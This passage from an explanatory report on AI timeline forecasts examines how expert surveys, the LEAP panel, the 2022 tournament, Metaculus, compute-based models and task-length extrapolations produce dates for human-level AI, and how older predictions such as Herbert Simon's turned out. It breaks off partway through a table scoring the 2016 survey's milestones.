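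It is more plausible that respondents picture different events when asked about tasks and about jobs. Read literally, the definitions rule out a gap in the direction the surveys found, but respondents may not read them literally. For "every task", they may picture a very capable general system, like those companies say they are building, while for "every occupation", having searched for the one hardest to automate, they may picture the day when the last surgeon or scientist could be replaced.

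The spread of the FAOL answers gives this some support. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave FAOL a probability near zero and another near one. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Some FAOL respondents may have had roughly the same thing in mind as the HLMI respondents, while others may have thought of a job they expected machines to be unable to do for centuries.

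This reading makes the two dates compatible, but it undermines 2047, the one people quote. If HLMI respondents were picturing a system that does nearly everything, they were forecasting an easier event than the one in the definition. The answers Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected suggest that the remaining few percent of tasks could add another 25 years.

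## How individual answers are turned into one date

In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three numbers about their own expectations for HLMI. Grace and colleagues used 1,714 such sets of answers to compute 2047 as the year when experts expect it.

The researchers fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the heights of all the curves in each future year, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. There are other reasonable ways to fit and average the curves, and in 2024 Adamczewski tried many of them on the same data.

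### Fitting a curve to three answers

The survey used two question formats, so there is no single year for which everyone gave a probability. The averaging therefore needs whole curves.

Grace and colleagues gave every respondent a curve from the gamma family, which statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its exact form: the shape, k, determines how lopsided it is, and the scale, θ (theta), stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The speed at which the curve is rising after t years is

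f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

where Γ(k), the gamma function, makes the total probability come to 100%.

The imaginary researcher's answers of 5, 20 and 50 years are easy to fit. With k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years, the curve reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 years and 90% after 53 years.

Most people's answers won't fit so well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can generally pass through only two chosen points. Suppose her last answer had been 200 years, because she thinks the problem could take centuries if current methods fail. The same curve still matches her first two answers, but it puts the chance of HLMI by year 200 at more than 99.99%, when she said 90%. A gamma curve that matched her answers for 20 and 200 years would put the chance by year 5 at over 30%, when she said 10%.

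Grace and colleagues chose between imperfect curves like these by squared error. For each curve, they squared the gap between the stated and the fitted probability at each of the three points, added the squares, and picked the curve with the smallest total. The first curve misses one answer by 0.1, for a total of 0.01, and the second misses one by more than 0.2, for a total of more than 0.04. This method therefore selects the first curve, which does not reflect her doubts about the long run.

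Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. He judged more than 15% of the fits he examined to be extremely poor. When a curve matched only two of the three answers, it always matched the 50% answer and missed either the 10% or the 90% one.

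He recommends measuring the misfit by log loss. For a stated probability p and a fitted probability q, this is

−[p · log(q) + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)]

If someone says 90%, squared error penalises fitted values of 80% and 99.98% almost equally. Log loss penalises 99.98% more than ten times as heavily as 80%, because 99.98% replaces the person's real doubt with near certainty.

These faults badly distort some individuals' views but hardly affect the combined forecast. Even if 15% of the curves were wrong by ten percentage points in the same direction in the same year, the average would move by only 1.5 points. Adamczewski also tried his own curves, which pass through all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast again barely changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

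Gamma curves also represent "never" poorly, because they all eventually approach 100%. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. If someone answered 20 years for 10%, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, the fitted curve would probably match the first two answers and then rise to near certainty within a few centuries.

### Three ways to average

Averaging the years people gave, without using the curves, fails because a few very large answers can greatly raise the mean. Among respondents who gave years for set probabilities, the median wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. When "never" counts as 100 million years, fewer than one "never" in every hundred answers is enough to produce that mean.

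Analysts therefore usually take one future year at a time and combine the probabilities for that year from each respondent's curve. The table shows three ways of doing this for three made-up respondents.

| By the year | Optimist | Moderate | Sceptic | Mean probability | Median probability | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 5% | 0.1% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| 2050 | 90% | 40% | 2% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
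| 2100 | 99% | 80% | 10% | 63% | 80% | 78% |

The mean adds the three probabilities and divides by three, and the median takes the middle one. For the geometric mean of odds, we first turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the chance that the event doesn't happen. For 2050 this gives odds of 9, 0.67 and 0.02. Their product is about 0.12, and the cube root of that is 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of 33%.

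If we join the points with straight lines, all three methods reach 50% in the 2060s. Their results differ much more for 2030, where the mean gives a probability five times as high as the geometric mean does. A headline that gives only the 50% year would leave out this difference.

Grace and colleagues used the mean, which gives every respondent the same influence but barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. Adamczewski illustrates this with two forecasters, one of whom says 10%. If the other says 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean falls only from 5.5% to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This greater sensitivity is an advantage if the second forecaster has good grounds for being so sure, and a fault if she is overconfident.

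The geometric mean doesn't work when someone gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. If the sceptic in the table said 0% for 2050, her odds would be zero, so the product would be zero and the group's forecast would be 0%, whatever the other two thought. A single answer of 100% would make the forecast 100%, because its odds are infinite. If one person said 0% and another said 100%, the result would be undefined.

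This happens constantly in the survey data. Many respondents entered 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1. Analysts can avoid the problem by moving extreme values inwards, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result depends heavily on the limit they choose. Adamczewski found that the geometric mean was close to the ordinary mean when he set the limits at about 10% and 90%. He thought this discarded too much, since the survey had explicitly asked people about those probabilities.

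He settled on the median. It gives the same curve whether an analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability, and one extreme answer has little effect on it. But it ignores how strongly people on either side disagree. The sceptic in the table could raise her 2050 figure from 2% to 39% without changing the median. The median can also be unstable when opinion is split in two, as it was over FAOL. If 49 people gave a probability near zero and 51 gave one near 100%, the median would be near 100%, but it would fall to near zero if two people changed their minds.

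Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option. He says he chose the median only for convenience, and he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

### One forecast for tasks and jobs

His other large change was to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers. He regards them as answers to two versions of one question and gave them equal weight, although more people answered the HLMI version. This table shows his merged forecast beside his recalculation of the original forecasts.

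| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median of exact-fit curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% year for FAOL is 2110 in Adamczewski's analysis and 2116 in Grace and colleagues' paper. Adamczewski rewrote the analysis from scratch because the earlier code was a set of notebooks that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order.

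Most of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from merging the HLMI and FAOL questions, rather than from a better averaging method. When Adamczewski applied his method to each question separately, the years he got for a 50% chance were very similar to the published ones.

A rough calculation from the table supports this. Between about 2050 and 2110, the original HLMI curve rises from 50% to 80% and the FAOL curve from 20% to 50%. If both rise in straight lines, their mean reaches 50% in about 2080. The real curves probably rise faster at first, which would bring the date closer to 2073. Merging the two curves therefore produces nearly the whole shift by itself.

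The choice of average matters much more at the two ends. The mean of two curves can't reach 80% until at least one of them does, so merging alone would have put the 80% year between 2110 and 2843. Adamczewski's 2103 is earlier than both, which must be due mainly to the median, since the exact-fit curves made little difference. Merging with the original average would have given a 20% chance by about 2036, and the median moves this to 2048. The median therefore makes the group look more certain, with 55 years between the 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 in the original HLMI forecast.

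The year 2843 also results largely from taking the mean of the curves. If a fifth of the curves stay near zero for centuries, the mean can't rise much above 80% during that time, however sure everyone else is. A large minority of FAOL respondents had curves like this. The date reflects their scepticism, but few if any of them can have had the twenty-ninth century in mind.

Whether to merge the two questions depends on what respondents understood by them, because if they pictured different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. A reader who wants to know when AI will be generally capable might reasonably prefer the HLMI date, because the FAOL date may include obstacles found in only a few occupations. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already merge answers that differ widely because of wording, since 2047 combines the two question formats. Anyone who objects on principle to merging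 such answers would have to reject 2047 too. Adamczewski rates his confidence in merging the two questions as moderate.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes his changes as improvements, and AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. But the merged date has not replaced the separate ones. For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives 2098 for FAOL, 56 years after the HLMI date.

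### Disagreement behind the average

A combined curve mixes how unsure each person is with how much people disagree. Suppose half of a group were certain that HLMI would arrive in 2035 and the other half were certain of 2095. Their average curve would stay at 50% for the sixty years in between, as if the members had no idea when HLMI would arrive.

The 95% confidence band on Grace and colleagues' charts reflects only sampling error, not the range of expert opinion. It became narrower in 2023 because more people took part. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

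He instead shades the middle half of the curves, leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. In the merged data, the middle half of respondents gave full automation chances between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

Some of this spread comes from differences in the wording and format of the questions, but answers still vary widely when everyone is asked the same question. Among those who estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. Even for the job of retail salesperson, the middle half of the answers for 20 years ran from 30% to 90%.

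### Which date people repeat

Adamczewski's evidence that the HLMI date gets far more coverage than the FAOL date comes from the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing Grace and colleagues' paper. Of the seven that reported at least one of these dates, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

The seven articles are a small sample of mostly academic papers, so the count is not direct evidence about the press. At least two news headlines show the same preference, though. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives only the earlier date. VentureBeat's headline also used the HLMI forecast, as a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks within 20 years, although the article covered both questions.

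Writers who mention both dates can still mislead. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts 2047 first and says that FAOL comes later because it also requires "economic deployment". This wrongly makes the gap look like a natural delay between inventing machines and using them.

Adamczewski's main argument for a merged forecast is that it is futile to publish two dates and hope readers will remember both, because people will pick the one that suits them. But a single merged year would hide the effect of question wording, which is one of the survey's most important findings.

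His advice on quoting a forecast is useful whichever method one prefers. He urges writers to give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of only the 50% year, so that readers can see that the forecast covers decades. When there is room, he adds the range of the middle half of respondents. When space is very short, he suggests writing that experts think full automation most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. That version leaves out too much, because it omits both the disagreement among respondents and the forecast's 40% chance of a date outside the range.

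In 2023, the average forecast of 1,714 AI researchers gave a 20% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) by 2031, and an 80% chance by 2110, if science continued undisrupted. Individual researchers' answers varied widely, typically from a 4% to a 75% chance of HLMI within 20 years. When 774 of the survey's respondents considered every occupation instead of every task, the average forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' answers to critics, asks readers to treat all such figures as "rough estimates", so a writer summarizing them could round the years to the nearest decade.

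## Forecasting panels, public platforms and explicit models

An ESPAI respondent fills in a fifteen-minute questionnaire once, and the next round goes mostly to other people. By contrast, members of a standing panel answer repeatedly and explain their reasons, users of a public platform can change a forecast on any day, and modellers write down the assumptions that produce their date. The dates from these three sources range from 2028 to 2060, partly because they refer to different events.

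### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, began surveying the same group of people every month. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), says the panel (LEAP) tracks the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute recruited more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. The experts include 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom work for one of five leading companies, and 119 who work on AI policy.

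ESPAI's organisers invite everyone on a list of authors, whereas the institute chose LEAP's experts for their standing. LEAP therefore reaches company staff whom ESPAI tends to miss, but nobody can calculate how well a hand-picked group represents a field. The mix of professions, at least, seems to matter little, since only 32 of 408 comparisons between the expert groups in the first three waves showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

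The panel's most recent AGI dates come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists had to imagine a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
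- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. Panelists then assumed that this would happen and gave a year. The median expert's year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

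The panel's figures imply an even chance of AGI by about 2057, though people will probably quote 2050. The panel gave an 80% chance that AGI happens at all and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and I estimated that date by drawing a straight line between the published points. The estimate is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people.

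The event also differs from HLMI. It excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, which should make it easier to reach. But the machine has to beat very good professionals, and most of the panel has to agree that it does. A footnote in the institute's summary gives another definition, a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The forecast date does not apply to that definition.

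The reports on the next two waves don't give a new date for AGI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report on the ninth wave, covers catastrophes and cybercrime. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, its report on the tenth, covers the possible benefits.

A panel's main advantage is that it can show people changing their minds. In mid-2025 and again in the eighth wave, panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. A change in who replied can't explain these increases, though it might explain a change between two ESPAI rounds. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants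 raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

The institute wants to score its panelists, so it needs a way to decide what happened. For some questions it uses the panel's own later opinion, which has already caused one serious misunderstanding.

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world closest to the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the question had not asked for that probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal worked out what difference this makes.

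Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will choose "rapid" mistakenly if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

Reporting her answer as the chance of rapid progress would turn her 23% into 36%.

The question panelists actually saw was even further from this, because they had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. A percentage of voters is not a probability. Someone who is 95% sure that a candidate will win an election may expect her to get only 55% of the vote. The scenario descriptions filled most of three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others did, so even the corrected result is hard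 to interpret.

The institute revised its report to state that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. It still defended asking about the panel's votes, which can be counted, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true and so be unable to score a direct forecast. titotal accepts this as a reason to include such questions but would also ask directly how likely the scenarios are, so that readers learn what the experts believe.

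Bouchard also objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, that panelists had no option for progress slower than the survey's slow scenario. That scenario, the slowest of three, included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less may have taken it as a hint about the least they should expect.

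The AGI question from 2026 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. Doubts about the panel's judgment should have little effect on the 80% figure. With the error rates in the example above, someone who was 80% sure of AGI would answer 76%. Such doubts could affect the date more. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. The institute has announced LEAP only as a three-year project, so it is unclear whose votes would decide the question in 2050.

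### The 2022 tournament

Before LEAP, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on long-range forecasting questions, alone and in teams, for four months in 2022. The rules rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, includes two questions about timing.

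One question was when a single AI system would pass a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The other was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their median for the tests, even though people use "AGI" for both. The experts also expected Bostrom's affirmation later than the tests, by about ten years, but only 12 to 15 of them answered the question about Bostrom.

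The four months of discussion left a record of why people disagreed. In one team, the main division was between members who extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two and members who looked back over about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions by AI researchers. A questionnaire that collects only numbers would show that their forecasts differed by decades, but not that they were extrapolating from different periods.

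A follow-up survey after the tournament shows that question wording affects superforecasters' answers too. Their median probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 was 3.8%. The survey defined this as any scenario in which the world economy's output in one year exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. On a separate question about the same jump in output by 2100, without the label, their median was 3%. The experts gave 16% for the earlier deadline and 10% for the later one. Both groups' answers are inconsistent, because any jump that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. People may think of a particular story when they see "AI" in a question, but when the question is about economic growth, they may remember that the world economy has never grown that fast.

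### Metaculus and its two questions

Anyone can enter a forecast on the site Metaculus and revise it later. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its two best-known questions about AGI opened in 2020, and each has a list of tests that a single system must pass.

For the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the system must:

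- hold a text conversation well enough for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

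The stronger question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Its criteria, as reproduced on a Manifold prediction market of the same name, require a two-hour conversation in which the participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on exam questions from dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Neither question has criteria about jobs or costs, so a system could pass every test while people still did most work.

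The biggest recorded change came in 2022. A tournament team wrote that year that the median for the stronger question had fallen by 15 years within months, to 2042. The team attributed the fall to a series of new models, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. By the end of October, before ChatGPT was released, the median was 2040. AI Impacts surveyed researchers that summer, but their date for HLMI fell only in the next round. A platform with daily updates can show when a shift begins, but surveys a year or more apart cannot.

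The stronger question's median later fell as far as April 2030, when about 1,500 people had made forecasts. It then rose to June 2033 by late October 2025, with a range from 2028 to 2045 (Metaculus, 2020). It was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the page stored by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in late July, according to Metaculus' own list of questions. The weaker question's median was 2028 in October 2022, moved to December 2026 at one point, and was back at August 2028 by July 2026. That is close to where it was almost four years earlier, so the expected wait has shrunk from about six years to two.

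The site's medians are not always consistent when read as a single forecast. At one time the median was October 2027 for the weaker question and July 2032 for the stronger one. The median for a linked question implied that the first superintelligent AI would arrive about 42 months after the weaker milestone, in spring 2031, more than a year before the stronger question's "general AI system". Different people answer each question, and some may expect a machine to surpass human intelligence before it can build a model car.

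Metaculus may have the same selection problem as the early conference polls, since Bouchard notes that the site is popular in communities where many people expect AGI soon.

### Biological anchors

A model gives a date that other people can recalculate. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known one in 2020. She used the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, or "anchors", to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, based on trends in hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Her median estimate was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

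The estimate from biology is the most disputed assumption, but changing the economic projections alone can move the date by decades. Hadshar reports that the institute kept Cotra's estimate of the computation needed and replaced some of her other inputs with forecasts from the tournament's superforecasters. This lowered the chance that the computation would be affordable by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and the chance would not reach 50% until the late 2080s.

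Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, similarly compares the superforecasters' forecasts with a model by the research organisation Epoch. The gap comes from different assumptions about how fast spending on a training run will grow. Epoch's default range was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11%. After ten years, spending would be 19 to 660 times as high under Epoch's assumption, but only two or three times as high under the superforecasters'. This difference could lead the two groups to forecast different decades even if they agreed completely about brains and algorithms. The superforecasters' general record is a reason for caution about their estimate, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

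### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, starts its forecasts from what current AI systems can do. Its main data used to be METR's time horizons. METR gives AI systems software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The project extrapolates this length to the level it thinks an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians were late 2029 and early 2032.

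We can approximate the calculation by hand. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 3 hours and 6 minutes. Kokotajlo requires an automated coder to have the same success rate on tasks that take people a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The task length would have to double a little over nine times to reach that. At his estimate of four months per doubling, this would take just over three years, until mid-2029. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would take only 25 months, until mid-2028. If the doubling time were a steady seven months, the date would be late 2031.

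The forecast therefore depends most on whether the trend bends upwards, as in the equation for an intelligence explosion with φ above 1. The AI Futures Project concedes in a later update that people strongly disagree about this and that predictions can differ vastly as a result. It adds that nobody knows which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. Kokotajlo had cut the task length he required from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change brings the date forward by about six months.

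For these reasons the project now gives most weight to a different measure, how many times faster AI makes the programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates a factor of 2 today. He assumes that the gain (the factor minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a factor of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the present factor were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take 44 months. Part of the evidence for the factor comes from AI company staff's estimates of their own productivity, which the project thinks are probably too high.

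A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods give similar dates, and the update made the project's forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo takes the agreement as a reason for a little more confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method, but the same three authors chose them all, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

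The authors also adjust the model's results. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he lowers to 60% to account for factors it leaves out. All these forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it.

### How much the definitions explain

The table puts these dates next to the events they refer to. Each is the year for a 50% chance unless it says otherwise.

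| Who and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' respondents, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL) | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
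| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and tests of knowledge, coding and game-playing | 2060 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | 2046 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker question: conversation, pronouns, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger question: two-hour Turing test, model car, exam questions and coding | October 2032 |
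| Cotra, 2022 | Software changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2040 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | mid-2030 |

The earliest dates are for the narrowest events, so Kokotajlo's 2028 and the LEAP experts' 2050 don't directly contradict each other. An AI that can replace programmers might still be unable to replace lawyers or managers. The LEAP experts made a similar distinction in the same wave, where their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI.

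Definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, because groups also disagree about nearly identical events. At the end of October 2022, the tournament's superforecasters expected one system to pass their set of tests in 2060, and its experts in 2046. The Metaculus median for a similar but harder set, which included the model car, was 2040. If definitions were the only difference, Metaculus should have had the latest date.

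The panel and the AI Futures Project also disagree about when METR's 80% time horizon will reach eight hours. The LEAP experts' median date was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. At Kokotajlo's rate of four months per doubling, the horizon would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

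## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

The disagreement over METR's eight-hour tasks will be settled within a few years, but the outcomes of many older predictions about AI are already known. Some of these predictions came from famous individuals, and others came from respondents to the 2016 survey, who estimated when AI would reach dozens of narrower achievements as well as HLMI.

### Simon's twenty years

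The best-known failed prediction comes from Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research in the 1950s and later won the Nobel prize in economics. In *The shape of automation for men and management*, Simon (1965) predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" (quoted in AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of failed predictions).

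Simon's prediction is close to the definition of HLMI, although he set no condition on cost. He gave a deadline of 1985, and no machine was close by then. Sixty years after he wrote, AI researchers still estimate that HLMI will not reach a 50% chance of having arrived until the 2040s.

In a 1957 talk quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), Simon also said that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create". A year later he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. Open Philanthropy suggests that one reason for the early optimism may be that some researchers thought it would be fairly easy to find out how the human mind works, and that they could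 then copy it.

People still repeat Simon's prediction because it was so wrong, which makes it a poor guide to what his colleagues thought. When Michie polled researchers seven years later, their median answer was 50 years. Researchers who made public predictions in those decades seem to have been more optimistic than those who only answered a poll. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists six predictions from before 1980, all with a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years. If early and late predictions were alike, that would happen less than 2% of the time.

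### A collection of 95 predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) searched the literature for every prediction about AI made since 1950. They found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a predictor gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that. He used the midpoint for a range and the median expert's answer for a survey. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess at some wordings, since "within thirty years" could mean a range or an end date. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong says the predictions include his own 2007 forecast of AI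 in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stands by.

The resulting dates disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The evidence didn't support this, because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their own expected death. There was more support for the second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead.

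They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and the 15 predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it sounds, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The failures were therefore bound to be mostly old predictions that had expected AI soon. None of the 95 predictions could have come true yet, because human-level AI did not exist.

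The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Another column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" there, the same as the supposed number of experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

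An expert who gave an argument for a date was therefore counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on experts' opinions could be counted as an expert. Five people, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong then repeated the count, sorting people by occupation instead.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
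| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

As at the early conferences, people working directly on AGI expected it soonest. The samples are tiny, though, and the 54% for AGI researchers appears to represent seven of 13 people. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but only about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers chose such a date, so the joke fits them less well than it fits the enthusiasts.

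AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI, and adding a few missing predictions, which left 65. The number of years people expected to wait had hardly any relation to when they made the prediction (a correlation of 0.13). The predicted date therefore kept moving later, although most of the predictions came from a single twenty-year period, which left little time for the expected wait to change.

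It is unclear how much of this applies to surveys. People choose to publish predictions, often because the date is surprising or supports a cause. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with public predictions from similar people. About half of the seven gave later dates than the public predictions, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts estimated the typical difference at around a decade. Surveys therefore seem somewhat less optimistic than public predictions, but their later dates are not necessarily more accurate.

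### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 survey allows a better test because its respondents predicted when 32 specific milestones would be reached, as well as HLMI. Grace and colleagues pointed out at the time that many of these predictions could be checked within a decade, which would show how reliable the experts were. The respondents' combined forecasts gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in the summer of 2026.

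In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander scored all 32 milestones, with judges ruling on some of the harder cases. The table covers seven of those milestones and the survey's separate question about truck drivers, and it includes more recent outcomes. The later verdicts are based on public demonstrations and company announcements, not judges' rulings.

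| Milestone | 50% likely by | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | Clearly met, about on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2022 | Robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but have usually been slower than people | Clearly missed its date |
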